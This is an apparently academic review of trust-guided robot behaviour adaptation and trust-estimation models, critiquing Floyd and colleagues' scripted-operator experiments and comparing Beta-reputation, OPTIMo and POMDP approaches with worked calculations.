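| Speed-focused | 95% | 5% |
| Safety-focused | 5% | 95% |
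| Balanced | 95% | 95% |

The "balanced" script is the strictest of the three because it objects to both faults nearly every time. Its name is a little misleading, since a person who balanced speed against safety might accept some delay to avoid a collision.

### Which behaviours did the operators accept?

The speed-focused operator accepted speeds from 3.5 to 10 metres per second and padding from 0.1 to 1.9 metres. The safety-focused operator accepted the full range of speeds, starting at 0.5 metres per second, but only with padding of 0.4 to 1.9 metres. The balanced operator required both the higher speeds and the wider padding. No operator accepted 2.0 metres of padding, because it left the robot no route to the goal.

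These ranges fit the scripts. At a steady 3.5 m/s the robot covers about 52 metres in 15 seconds, but at 3 m/s it covers only 45, so the minimum speed probably just reflects the time limit on a route of around 50 metres.

The one surprising result was at a padding of 0.9 metres, where the narrow gap made the robot too slow for the speed-focused and balanced operators but not for the safety-focused one. Floyd and colleagues concluded that even someone with a good general idea of what an operator wants could choose a behaviour that only seems trustworthy. This is a fair argument for trying behaviours out, although an engineer would also have found the problem by driving the route a few times in the simulator.

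A few limits on speed and padding account for nearly all of the results. For the speed-focused operator, 14 of the 20 speeds are fast enough and 18 of the 20 paddings are acceptable, so 252 of the 400 possible behaviours (63%) are acceptable. The same calculation gives 78% for the safety-focused operator and 51% for the balanced one, after leaving out the middle speeds that fail at 0.4 metres of padding. In the experiment, the operators accepted the robot's first, randomly chosen behaviour in 64%, 76% and 47% of trials, respectively. The calculations assume that every other combination within the limits was acceptable, and the close agreement suggests that most were.

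The average settings are less informative than the ranges. The robot's final speed averaged 6.0 m/s with the speed-focused operator, 5.9 with the balanced one, and 5.3 both with the safety-focused operator and when settings were drawn at random. The first two averages are significantly higher than the other two. Mean padding was 1.0 metre in all four conditions, with no significant differences.

Floyd and colleagues explain the padding result by noting that the safety-focused and balanced operators rejected only the lowest 15% of paddings, whereas too-slow speeds made up 30% of the speed settings. The 2.0-metre setting was also useless, and losing it from the top of the range partly offset the loss of the lowest values. Together, these exclusions raise the average only slightly, from 1.05 metres for an even spread over all 20 settings to 1.15 metres for an even spread from 0.4 to 1.9 metres.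 The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the robot ignored the safety-focused operator's wishes.

The average speed for the speed-focused operator was 6.0 m/s, lower than the 6.75 m/s that an even spread from 3.5 to 10 m/s would give. This is probably because a robot that starts too slowly speeds up only until the operator stops objecting. If the robots that started fast enough averaged 6.75 m/s, those that started too slowly must have finished at roughly 4 m/s. So in about three trials in ten, an operator who wanted speed got a robot that moved barely fast enough to meet the deadline, although it could go more than twice as fast.

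This happens because the robot looks for a behaviour that the operator will tolerate and, once it has found one, does not look for a better one. The speed-focused script also gave it no incentive to go faster, since the script treats arriving after 14 seconds the same as arriving after 6. A person in a hurry would probably prefer the earlier arrival.

### How many behaviours did the robot try?

In their workshop paper, Floyd and colleagues compared the random walk with case-based reasoning. They added a condition in which one of the three operators, chosen at random, controlled the robot in each trial. The robot had no information about which operator was in control. The table gives the mean number of behaviours the robot tried per trial, including the first, with 95% confidence intervals.

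| Method | Speed-focused operator | Safety-focused operator | Balanced operator | Mixed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 20.3 (±3.4) | 2.8 (±0.3) | 27.0 (±3.8) | 14.6 (±2.9) |
| Case-based | 1.6 (±0.2) | 1.3 (±0.1) | 1.8 (±0.2) | 1.6 (±0.1) |

The case-based robot tried significantly fewer behaviours than the other robot in all four conditions, and both settled on similar behaviours. It made more than 90% fewer attempts with the speed-focused operator.

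The random-walk averages combine many trials that needed no search with some very long ones. The speed-focused operator accepted the first behaviour in 64% of trials, which count as one attempt each. For the overall average to be 20.3, the remaining 36% must have averaged

(20.3 − 0.64 × 1) / 0.36 ≈ 55 behaviours.

The operator rejected all but the last of these, and each rejection took at least five interruptions or failures. A trial in which the robot had to adapt therefore involved about 270 interruptions or failures on average. The operator cannot tell that a run is late until 15 seconds have passed, so if most of the interruptions were for lateness, the operator spent more than an hour watching and stopping the robot before it drove fast enough.

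The same calculation gives about 50 behaviours and 245 interruptions or failures for the balanced operator, but only 8 or 9 behaviours and fewer than 40 interruptions or failures for the safety-focused one. In the longest trials with the speed-focused and balanced operators, the robot tried 126 behaviours, which means at least 625 interruptions or failures. A scripted operator can continue indefinitely, but Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that a human would be unlikely to keep using a robot that behaved badly for so long. This was one of their reasons for adding a memory.

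The memory made adaptation much easier to tolerate. Assuming the speed-focused operator again accepted 64% of first behaviours, the case-based robot tried an average of about 2.7 behaviours in each trial where it had to adapt. That means about eight interruptions, which a patient person might accept from a new robot.

The number of stored cases also indicates how often the robot could adapt using those cases alone. Each case came from a search that used a random walk, so the 24 cases collected with the speed-focused operator mean that the robot used a random walk in 24 of the 500 trials. The operator would have rejected the first behaviour in about 180 trials, and in about 156 of these the robot found an acceptable behaviour from its stored cases alone. It did about equally well with the other two operators, and slightly less well when the operators were mixed.

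### Would random choice have worked as well?

The case-based robot's advantage depends on what it is compared with, and the random walk was a weak rival. A simpler method would be to forget about past rejections and draw a new behaviour at random from all 400 each time. If the operator accepts a share a of all behaviours, each draw succeeds with probability a, and the average number of draws is

a + 2a(1 − a) + 3a(1 − a)² + … = 1/a.

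The acceptance rates for the first behaviour provide an estimate of a. With a = 0.64, for example, the robot would need about 1.6 attempts (1/0.64). Neither 2014 paper includes this comparison.

No method that starts with a random behaviour can average fewer than 1 + (1 − a) attempts, where a is the probability that the operator accepts the first behaviour. A robot that always chose correctly after the first rejection would achieve this average, because it would need a second attempt only when the operator rejected its first behaviour.

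| Operator | First behaviour accepted | New random draws | Case-based | Best possible after a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 64% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Safety-focused | 76% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | 47% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mixed | 62% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The figures for the mixed condition assume that each operator controlled a third of the trials. Random drawing would have done as well as the case-based robot with the speed-focused and safety-focused operators, and almost as well with the others. The memory made a noticeable difference only with the balanced operator, where it reduced the average by about a third of an attempt per trial.

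These averages slightly understate how well the case-based robot eventually performed because they include its early trials, when it had few or no cases. Floyd and colleagues report that, as its memory grew, it generally needed only one case-based change to find an acceptable behaviour. By then its results would have been close to those in the last column. But even a perfect memory could save only about 0.6 of an attempt over random drawing with the balanced operator, and 0.2 or less with the other two. This experiment left too little room for improvement to distinguish a very good method from a mediocre one.

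The random walk did so badly because it stays close to behaviours that the operator has already rejected, and neighbouring behaviours usually share the same fault. For an operator who wants speed, the six speeds below 3.5 m/s and the 20 paddings form a block of 120 unacceptable behaviours. A robot that starts at 1 m/s has to increase its speed by five steps to leave the block. With this operator, the time that each behaviour lasted is almost no help to the robot, so it can spend a long time changing the padding or slowing down further. By contrast, a random draw lands outside the block 70% of the time.

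For the safety-focused operator, the block of unacceptable low paddings is only three steps wide. The random walk can leave that block quickly, which is probably why the walk needed 2.8 attempts on average.

Drawing behaviours at random would become much less effective if the robot had more settings. Suppose a robot has m settings and the operator accepts 70% of the values of each, independently of the others, and so accepts a fraction 0.7ᵐ of all behaviours. To find an acceptable behaviour, the robot would need an average of about 2 draws with two settings, 6 with five, 35 with ten and 1,250 with twenty. A memory of behaviours that earlier operators accepted could be very valuable to a robot with many settings.

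Building up that memory would take long searches, however, and an experiment with two settings cannot show whether the savings would outweigh the cost.

Choosing behaviours at random would also be risky on a real vehicle, which might go from creeping along well clear of everything to passing pedestrians at 10 m/s with ten centimetres to spare. Stored cases at least contain behaviours that some operator has accepted, and small steps avoid sudden changes. But the robot in the experiments chose its first behaviour at random, so it ran the same risk at the start of every trial.

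### Did the operators need different behaviours?

The scripted operators have compatible preferences, unlike the two operators in the city example. The speed-focused operator tolerates collisions without wanting them, and the safety-focused operator tolerates delay without wanting it, so a robot that drives quickly and hits nothing will satisfy both.

About 47% of randomly chosen behaviours passed with the balanced operator, and these should also pass with the speed-focused and safety-focused operators. The balanced operator objects to lateness as often as the speed-focused one and to collisions as often as the safety-focused one, so in any given run it is at least as likely to interrupt as either of them.

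An engineer could have made one of these behaviours the robot's only setting. The robot would then have needed one attempt with every operator, compared with 1.6 for the case-based robot in the mixed condition. Finding a suitable setting would not have been hard, because only a few limits define the acceptable ones. Designers could therefore have programmed trustworthy behaviour beforehand for this town and route, so the experiment does not support the claim that they cannot.

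Because the operators' preferences didn't conflict, the case-based robot may not have needed to tell the users apart in the mixed condition. Floyd and colleagues write that it could quickly do so and choose a trustworthy behaviour. It did find acceptable behaviours quickly, but any solution stored from a search with the balanced operator would have suited whoever was in charge. Even a solution from the wrong operator would often work by chance, since each operator accepts at least about half of all behaviours.

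A better test would use operators with conflicting preferences. For example, one might want the robot to stay close to a group of people while another wants it to keep its distance. The robot would then have to adapt, and its memory would help only if it retrieved cases from the right kind of operator.

### Patrolling and looking for threats

Later in 2014 the group added a second scenario, in which the robot patrolled and looked for threats. They had said in the workshop paper that they would move on to more complex tasks with more adjustable settings, such as scouting for hazardous devices in a town. Two scripted operators controlled the robot, one speed-focused, as before, and the other "detection-focused". The group reported that reusing earlier searches significantly reduced the number of behaviours the robot had to try before it found an acceptable one.

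This scenario may come closer to a real conflict. Looking carefully for threats usually takes time, so a patrol that satisfies the detection-focused operator could easily be too slow for the speed-focused one. That depends on how long the robot needed to examine things and how strict the time limit was. If many behaviours were both quick and thorough enough, a fixed setting would have worked here too.

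*Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation* (Floyd and Aha, 2016) reports that the robot collected 25 cases from the two patrol operators combined. Floyd and Aha reused these cases to test whether the robot could explain its changes of behaviour. In the movement experiment, the robot had collected 33 cases from three operators. If it followed the same storage rule on patrol, it used a random walk in 25 searches and relied on its memory, or on a lucky first choice, in all the others.

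A small memory was thus enough for both tasks. But the patrol experiment also used a baseline robot that does not learn from earlier searches, so a significant improvement over it has the same weakness as in the movement experiment, unless acceptable patrol behaviours were much rarer. The share of patrol trials in which the operator accepted the first behaviour would settle this by showing how well random drawing would have done.

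### What the scripted operators leave out

Nothing in the scripts corresponds to trust. Floyd and colleagues describe the simulated operator as assessing its trust in the robot by how long the task takes, whether the robot completes it and whether it hits anything. The script checks for these faults and uses chance to determine whether to interrupt. It has no attitude that builds up over time or could differ from its behaviour. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the robot's score measures trust.

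The scripts also interrupt the robot only for the reasons it assumes, which are a late run, a failure or a collision. They never interrupt because of a change of plan, and the simulated operator watches every run without getting distracted. The simulations therefore cannot test how well the method works when the robot's assumptions are false.

Some of these complications would have been easy to add. The simulated operator could have ignored a third of the runs, or sent the robot somewhere else without warning in one run out of ten. It could also have had a level of trust that fell after each collision and recovered slowly, and been more likely to interrupt the robot as that level fell. Floyd and colleagues could then have tested the robot's estimate, still in simulation, by comparing its score with the operator's actual level of trust.

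The simulated operators' preferences stayed the same throughout each trial, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could cope with a change such as a hazardous cargo. The operators also had no memory, so none became more suspicious after the first fifty bad behaviours. This suited the robot's practice of resetting its trust score to zero each time it changed its behaviour.

Another limitation is that the movement experiment used a single route. Floyd and colleagues contrast their robot with software that learns a user's preferences for one predefined job, such as sorting e-mail or recommending products, and argue that their robot does not need to know its task in advance. In this experiment, however, the robot repeatedly drove towards the same kind of goal, and the gap at 0.9 metres of padding affected its results in trial after trial. The researchers recognise that they need other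 scenarios to show that the method does more than learn how someone likes a robot to move, and the patrol scenario was a step in that direction.

Success also depended on the robot's own judgement, because each trial ended as soon as its score passed the test. The researchers could then have given the robot another hundred commands and counted the interruptions. It would probably have done well with these operators, but less predictable ones would have shown how lenient the test was.

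The accepted ranges are the best evidence that the method did something useful. The robot had no information about the 15-second limit or which faults each operator minded, yet it settled on fast behaviours for one operator and behaviours with ample padding for another. It also moved away from the 0.9-metre padding without any information about the gap. Counting only completions and interruptions was enough to find acceptable settings for operators who were consistent and attentive.

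Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha planned a series of user studies to check their findings with people. The group does not seem to have published any, and Floyd and Aha's 2017 article on explanations still used simulated scenarios.

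## What does explicit feedback from the operator add?

The random-walk robot could try dozens of unacceptable behaviours with the speed-focused operator, because it could infer from the interruptions that something was wrong, but not what. A person watching would probably have said "too slow" after the first run. That remark is explicit feedback, which is anything the operator says about the agent's performance or their own trust in it. In 2015, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha extended their method so that the robot could use such feedback.

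### How much a remark narrows the search

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s with 0.5 m of padding, and the speed-focused operator keeps stopping it. The next step of the random walk has only a one-in-four chance of making it faster. If the operator says "too slow", the robot can rule out 2 m/s and the three speeds below it, whatever the padding. That removes only 80 of the 400 behaviours, but the robot also has reason to keep its padding, since the operator didn't complain about it. If it keeps the padding and picks one of the 16 higher speeds at random, it has a 14 in 16 (88%) chance of satisfying this operator. Averaged over the six starting speeds that are too low, the chance is 86%, compared with 63% for a new draw from all 400 behaviours. The feedback also lets the robot change its behaviour without waiting for five interruptions.

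With two settings the saving is modest, because random drawing already works well, but it grows quickly with more settings. If the operator again accepts 70% of the values of each setting, and names one wrong setting after each rejection, the robot can draw a new value for that setting only. Getting a setting right takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, draws on average, including the one in the starting behaviour, so m settings take about 1 + 0.43m attempts.

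| Number of settings | Average attempts, drawing every setting again | Average attempts, redrawing only the setting the operator names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 35 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 9.6 |

This assumes that operators talk about settings, but they usually talk about what they see. At 0.9 m of padding, where the narrow gap made the robot late at any speed, an operator would call the robot too slow. If the robot took the remark to be about its speed setting, it would keep trying higher speeds when it needed to change the padding. A fixed dictionary that links phrases to settings would therefore fail in one of the cases where the robot most needs help, so the robot has to find out which changes make a complaint stop.

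### Learning what the remarks mean

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha had other reasons for making the robot learn: busy teammates may comment rarely or never, and different teammates may use different words for the same fault. The 2015 robot therefore builds a model of the feedback it receives. The method is case-based, like the memory of earlier searches. The robot stores feedback in a "feedback base" and uses what it has learned when it adapts its behaviour.

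Suppose such a store records that one operator said "hurry up" during runs at 1, 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, with paddings of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8 m, and never during faster runs. The runs with the remark were all slow, but their paddings varied, so the robot can connect the phrase with low speed without understanding English. If another operator says "we're late" in the same circumstances, the robot can treat the two phrases alike. It can also predict that the first operator would complain about 1.5 m/s, and avoid that speed even when that operator is too busy to comment.

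The researchers tested the extension in simulation with the speed-focused and detection-focused operators from the patrol scenario. They report that the robot learned a model of the operators' feedback and adapted better by using it. In one condition the operator gave feedback 100% of the time, unlike the sporadic feedback that motivated the work.

Less frequent remarks could still be enough, because the original robot waits for at least five interruptions or failures before it changes anything. If the operator comments on a fraction f of interruptions, independently each time, the chance of at least one comment in five interruptions is 1 − (1 − f)⁵. This is 41% for an operator who explains one interruption in ten, 67% for one in five and 97% for one in two. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an operator under pressure will probably say nothing for long stretches, which is also when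 bad behaviour does the most harm.

Real remarks would be harder to learn from than scripted ones. If a robot speeds up from 1 to 2 m/s and its operator says "better", the operator is comparing it with the last run and may still think it far too slow. People also have different habits of commenting, so silence is mildly good news from someone who mentions only faults but a warning from someone who usually praises good work. The feedback base combined remarks from both operators, which would be a problem if two people used the same phrase differently. One might say "slow down" to ask for a lower speed and the other to ask for a longer look at a suspicious object, so a robot with several teammates would need to keep track of who said what.

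### Explaining the change

An operator who sees a robot suddenly double its speed may wonder whether it is responding to them or malfunctioning. Floyd and Aha's next extension, published in 2016 and expanded in 2017, let the robot briefly explain why it had adapted. The robot bases its explanations on the operator's feedback. For example, after complaints about lateness, it could explain that it changed because it had been too slow.

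Floyd and Aha (2017) point out that the explanations reuse information from stored adaptation cases, so the robot doesn't have to collect or learn anything more. This holds for a robot that has already done the earlier learning. The 2016 version used the stored patrol cases and the feedback base from the condition where the operator always gave feedback, so the researchers tested the explanations with the fullest record of operator feedback the robot could have had.

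The explanations closely matched the simulated operators' own assessment of the robot. This is an advance on the 2014 robot, which could not give reasons. But the result concerns only diagnosis. A scripted operator has no trust that an explanation could raise, so the experiment could not show whether people would trust the robot more after hearing its reasons, or whether they would find the reasons clear. Such gaps are common in this field. Gates and Leake surveyed systems that explain case-based reasoning in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* and found that researchers had done little to assess how well the explanations perform.

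Explaining the change seems worthwhile even if it does nothing for trust. Suppose an operator stops the robot several times because a threat has appeared, and the robot announces that it is now driving more cautiously because the operator thought it was unsafe. The operator can see at once that the robot has misunderstood, and correct it. Without the announcement, the operator would notice only that the robot had become slower.

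In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, and then compared its behaviour before and after it had learned from them. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, though it sometimes had not. Some participants saw no demonstration of the change. Others saw the agent in the same situation as before, in a random one, or in one the researchers had chosen to show an informative difference between the old and new behaviour. The chosen situations made people significantly better at telling whether the update had helped or harmed the agent, and helped them calibrate their trust.

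Explanations like those Floyd and Aha's robot gives could strengthen this bias, because operators who are told that the robot has listened to them may take this as evidence that it has improved. Watching the robot use the old and new settings at the narrow gap would be more informative but would take more of their time.

### Asking how much the operator trusts the robot

Feedback such as "too slow" tells the robot what to change, but not how far the operator trusts it. Somebody has to ask the operator that directly, and researchers usually ask only once, after the run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, object that this hides changes in trust during the run and makes the answer prone to primacy-recency bias, which gives too much weight to the beginning and the end. For example, two robots that fail equally often could get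 different ratings because one of them failed in the last minute.

A robot can instead ask the operator about trust during the task. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) used direct feedback from the operator to track trust. The aim was for trust to follow the robot's performance from moment to moment, which would limit both undertrust and overtrust. A robot can compare ratings with its own performance, which it can't do with interruptions or comments. If ratings stay high while the robot is doing badly, that is evidence of overtrust. Floyd's score would rise in the same situation because the operator isn't interrupting, so the robot would not detect the problem.

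Each question takes up some of the operator's attention, which the robot was supposed to free. Abou Saleh's formula, which counts both direct interaction and distrustful watching as demands on attention, gives a rough idea of when asking is worthwhile. Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and in that time asks for one rating, which takes the operator 3 seconds to give. Asking is worthwhile only if the rating leads to a change that raises trust by at least 3/60, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. One rating of a new robot might easily lead to such a change, but the twentieth in a row probably wouldn't. The formula also leaves out the time lost when a question breaks the operator's concentration, which could be much more than 3 seconds.

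*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a way to collect trust ratings without prompting the operator. Participants commanded a remote robot arm, whose performance varied from trial to trial, as it sorted stowage aboard a simulated International Space Station. They could move a slider beside the video at any time to show how much they trusted the robot. This lets people choose a convenient moment to report their trust, but their silence is again ambiguous. If the slider stays at 70% for ten minutes, trust may be steady or the operator may have forgotten about the slider.

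### Using both kinds of feedback

| | Interruptions and completed commands | Comments on performance | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | With every command, if the operator is watching | When the operator has time and chooses to speak | When the robot asks, or when the operator moves a slider |
| Information | Whether the operator let the robot finish | Which fault the operator noticed | How much trust the operator reports |
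| Burden | None beyond the task itself | A few words | An answer each time, and a break in concentration |
| Likely misreading | Taking a change of plan for distrust, or inattention for approval | Changing the wrong setting, or taking "better" for "good enough" | Taking an old or careless answer for current trust |

Each source has different weaknesses, so a robot should gain from using more than one. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines language with action to learn the preferences of people who work with semi-autonomous agents, which is closer to learning a person's reward function than to estimating trust. If an operator takes the controls and steers wide of a parked car, the robot can see what they wanted in that place, but not whether they were worried about the car or preparing to turn. If the operator also says "Stay away from parked cars", the robot learns the reason and can apply it on other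 streets. The steering shows the robot how far away the operator meant.

Other researchers are trying to get more out of implicit feedback, so that people have to say less. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) turns a person's neural responses into a reward signal for a robot. In simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up and place objects while avoiding obstacles. It learned significantly better from this signal than from a sparse reward, which gives only occasional feedback, and about as well as from a dense one, which gives feedback throughout the task. Such a signal could reach the robot many times during a single command, whereas an interruption comes once at most. The timing would help the robot work out what it had done wrong, for instance if the response came just as it passed close to a wall. But the operator still has to be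 watching, and presumably has to wear the equipment that records the signals.

A much simpler combination would suit Floyd's robot. It could rely on interruptions while it searches, and ask "Shall I keep driving like this?" only when its score reaches +5 and it is about to accept a behaviour. The operator would answer once for each behaviour that passes, instead of once a minute. These answers would reveal most of the bad behaviours that pass the lenient test. An operator who had been busy elsewhere could also say that they hadn't been watching, which the robot cannot learn from its score.

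## Can trust be estimated better with a probabilistic model?

A robot that receives interruptions, comments and ratings has to combine them into one estimate of trust, which Floyd's counting formula cannot do. The formula indicates whether trust is rising or falling, but not how high it is or how sure the robot should be. It also discards its history each time the robot changes its behaviour. Floyd's group did not compare the formula's estimates with real operators' reports of their trust. Probabilistic models can estimate the level of trust and the uncertainty in that estimate, and they can retain more history. Researchers have compared several of these models with people's own ratings.

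### Separate counts for successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, keep two counts, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds a weight to α, and each failure adds a different weight to β. The two counts define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). The estimate is its mean:

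estimated trust = α / (α + β).

Suppose both counts start at 2, a completed command adds 1 to α, and an interruption adds 2 to β. Eight completed commands and three interruptions give α = 10 and β = 8, so estimated trust is 10/18, or about 0.56. The counting formula gives the same history a score of +5, and the robot simply concludes that its behaviour is trustworthy. It would reach that verdict after very different histories:

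| Completed | Interrupted | Counting score | α | β | Estimated trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +5 | 7 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3 | +5 | 10 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 20 | +5 | 27 | 42 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The operator in the last row has stopped the robot 20 times. The Beta estimate of their trust is below the midpoint, with fairly little uncertainty, while the counting formula does not distinguish them from the operator who never objected.

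Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three findings about how trust develops. Present trust depends on earlier trust, failures usually matter more than successes, and trust settles down with experience. In the example, a failure on the very first command would lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, but a failure after the 11 commands in the middle row would lower it only from 0.56 to 0.50. If a robot succeeds on a share r of its tasks, the estimate eventually settles at

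r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f),

where wₛ and w_f are the weights for success and failure. With weights of 1 and 2, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.67.

The same stability makes the model slow to react to a disaster. The model records only success or failure, so after 80 successes and 20 failures, one more failure lowers the estimate by about 0.01, even if the robot has just injured someone. The order of events does not affect the estimate either, so three failures followed by eight successes give the same result as eight successes followed by three failures.

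A longer memory is a drawback for a robot that changes its behaviour, because the trust estimate recovers slowly. If an operator interrupts the robot 25 times while it tries five bad behaviours, β rises to 52 and α stays at 2. The robot would then need 50 completed commands in a row to bring the estimate back to 0.5, however good its new behaviour was. Floyd's formula would disregard all the interruptions at once. Real operators' trust probably recovers at a rate between these two, but Guo and Yang's model assumes a robot of constant reliability, so their test does not show how fast.

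### How accurate is the Beta model?

The model uses four numbers for each person, the two starting counts and the two weights. Guo and Yang first fit these numbers to people who have already worked with the robot, to learn which values are common. A new user then rates their trust after each of a few training tasks, and the program looks for values that fit those ratings while staying fairly close to the common ones. The model can therefore give different estimates for two operators who watch the same runs. Abou Saleh's rules could do this only if somebody adjusted them for each operator.

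The test used existing data from 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats, and could look at only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' own threat detector was 70, 80 or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and the model had to predict these ratings.

Guo and Yang treated each participant in turn as the new user and the other 38 as earlier users. They gave the model the participant's ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. The model's root mean square error, an average that penalises large misses, was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. A model from 1992, which calculates trust from the previous trust value and the robot's performance, had an error of 0.101.

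On that schedule the robot asks for about 18 ratings in 100 trials, so the model reduces the need for questions but doesn't remove it. With a rating only every 25 trials after training, the error rose to 0.085. Most participants' trust changed early and then levelled off, so a robot that just repeated the last rating might also have done well. Including that baseline in the comparison would have shown how much the Beta model adds.

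Some people did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust kept swinging, and another "disbelievers", four participants who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. A robot may not be able to raise a disbeliever's trust rating by performing better.

### Estimating trust during a task

The Beta model revises its trust estimate only when a task ends, but Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) revise it at every step in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*. In their experiment, a person first guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a tile past an obstacle. The robot learned a reward function from these demonstrations that rates each step of its movement between −1 and 1. Steps rated above a threshold add to the success count and the rest to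 the failure count, with a discount intended to make older steps matter less.

A hurried operator and a cautious one would presumably demonstrate different movements, so this robot could judge its performance by a different standard for each. Guo and Yang's model can learn that two people react differently to a failure, but it requires them to share the same definition of failure.

The fitted weights were 3.8 for success and 4.5 for failure, but a few bad steps can outweigh many good ones because the model multiplies the success weight by the reward and the failure weight by an exponential of the reward's size. If the threshold lies between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, a step with a reward of 0.5 adds 1.9 to the success count, while a step with a reward of −0.5 adds 7.5 to the failure count.

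The evidence for this extension comes from one participant, a 25-year-old man with experience working with robots, who rated his trust on a seven-point scale after each task. Over five test tasks, the end-of-task estimates differed from his ratings by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Estimates from the researchers' own implementation of Guo and Yang's model were off by an average of 12.3 points, although they came closer on the first two tasks.

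These errors do not show how well the method tracks trust during a task, which is its new feature. During the first test task, the estimate fell from 16% to below 10% and then rose to 21%, but the participant gave a rating only at the end. His trust may have dipped and recovered in the same way, or it may not have changed until he saw where the tile ended up. Dagdanov and colleagues acknowledge that they could validate the estimates only at the points when participants gave ratings. They also warn that the model's confidence grows with every step simply because it has processed more steps.

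### Combining performance with interventions

Neither of these Beta models, as tested, used the operator's interventions as evidence of trust. Xu and Dudek (2015), in *OPTIMo*, combined the robot's performance with the operator's interventions and reports of trust. OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how a hidden quantity, here trust on a scale from 0 to 1, changes over time and affects what an observer can see. Xu describes the full method in his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016).

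The model divides the interaction into short windows, for example of five seconds, and goes through two stages in each. It first predicts how trust has probably changed, given the robot's performance p:

expected tₖ = tₖ₋₁ + b + w₁pₖ + w₂(pₖ − pₖ₋₁).

Here tₖ is trust in window k, b is the person's tendency to drift towards more or less trust, and the weights reflect how strongly the person responds to the robot's performance and to changes in it. The model spreads probability around the predicted value because the prediction may be wrong.

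It then checks each possible level of trust against what the operator did. The chance of an intervention is

S(a₀ + a₁tₖ + a₂(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) + a₃eₖ),

where S is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The first term, a₀, represents a person's general readiness to step in, and the next two represent the level of trust and its latest change. The last one, eₖ, records an outside reason to intervene, such as a new target. Levels of trust that make the operator's action likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

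A simplified case with only two levels shows how this works. Suppose the operator's trust is equally likely to be high or low, and that in any window an operator with high trust intervenes 10% of the time and one with low trust 40%. If the operator intervenes, the probability of high trust falls from 50% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

If the operator does nothing, the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Silence is therefore weaker evidence than an intervention, whereas Floyd's formula changes the estimate by the same amount for an interruption and a completed command unless someone sets the weights differently. If the operator has just chosen a new target, both kinds of operator might intervene 90% of the time. An intervention would then leave the probability at 50%, so the robot would not mistake the change of plan for distrust, as Floyd's robot does, provided it knew that the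 target had changed.

Two further kinds of operator feedback correct the estimate when available. Operators can press a button to report that their trust has increased, decreased or stayed the same, and they occasionally give a full trust rating. The model allows for some wrong presses, because people in Xu's study admitted to hitting "gained" or "lost" in haste when the system prompted them.

### What Xu's study found about interventions

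The data came from 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, coastlines and other boundaries. They could take over the steering at any time. Each person completed ten recorded sessions of about a minute. The system encouraged them to report changes in trust every five to ten seconds during a session, and they rated their trust at the end of each one.

How often a participant intervened in a session was closely related to the trust they reported, while the robot's own count of its failures was only weakly related. This supports the method used by Floyd's group, which relies on interruptions. It also suggests that models based on performance alone are less reliable, at least when the robot has to judge its own performance. Xu's drone recorded a failure only when its software produced no steering command, so it would have missed the times when the software steered it along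 the wrong road.

Participants flew every scenario twice. They intervened at about the same rate both times, but their trust ratings changed noticeably, so a robot that counted interventions would have missed the change. Ratings also differed greatly between individuals, so Xu trains a separate model for each person.

Xu reports that OPTIMo predicted trust ratings more accurately than several earlier models. Guo and Yang found it less accurate than their own model, with an error of 0.139 against 0.072. However, they had removed the interventions from OPTIMo so that every model used only the robot's performance. Interventions were the most informative part of the interaction in Xu's study, so Guo and Yang's comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of the full OPTIMo model.

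The study's design also limits how OPTIMo's estimates can be interpreted. Participants earned points at a tenth of the normal rate while they were steering, so even someone who distrusted the drone had a reason not to intervene. A different penalty could have changed the link between trust and intervention, and an operator in the field faces different consequences for intervening. Xu asked participants to judge only the robot's performance and to set aside any doubts about its intentions. OPTIMo therefore estimates trust in ability, and would not separate it from the doubts about integrity in the Delft car example.

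### Trust as a hidden state in a decision process

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration*, build the estimate into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. They treat the person's trust as the hidden part and learn the model from data. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and revises these after each action. If b(θ) is the present probability of trust level θ, the new probability of level θ′ is proportional to

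Σ P(θ′ | θ, outcome) × P(person's response | θ, robot's action) × b(θ),

added up over all the present levels. The middle factor plays the same part as OPTIMo's chance of an intervention, and the factor before it describes how the outcome changes trust.

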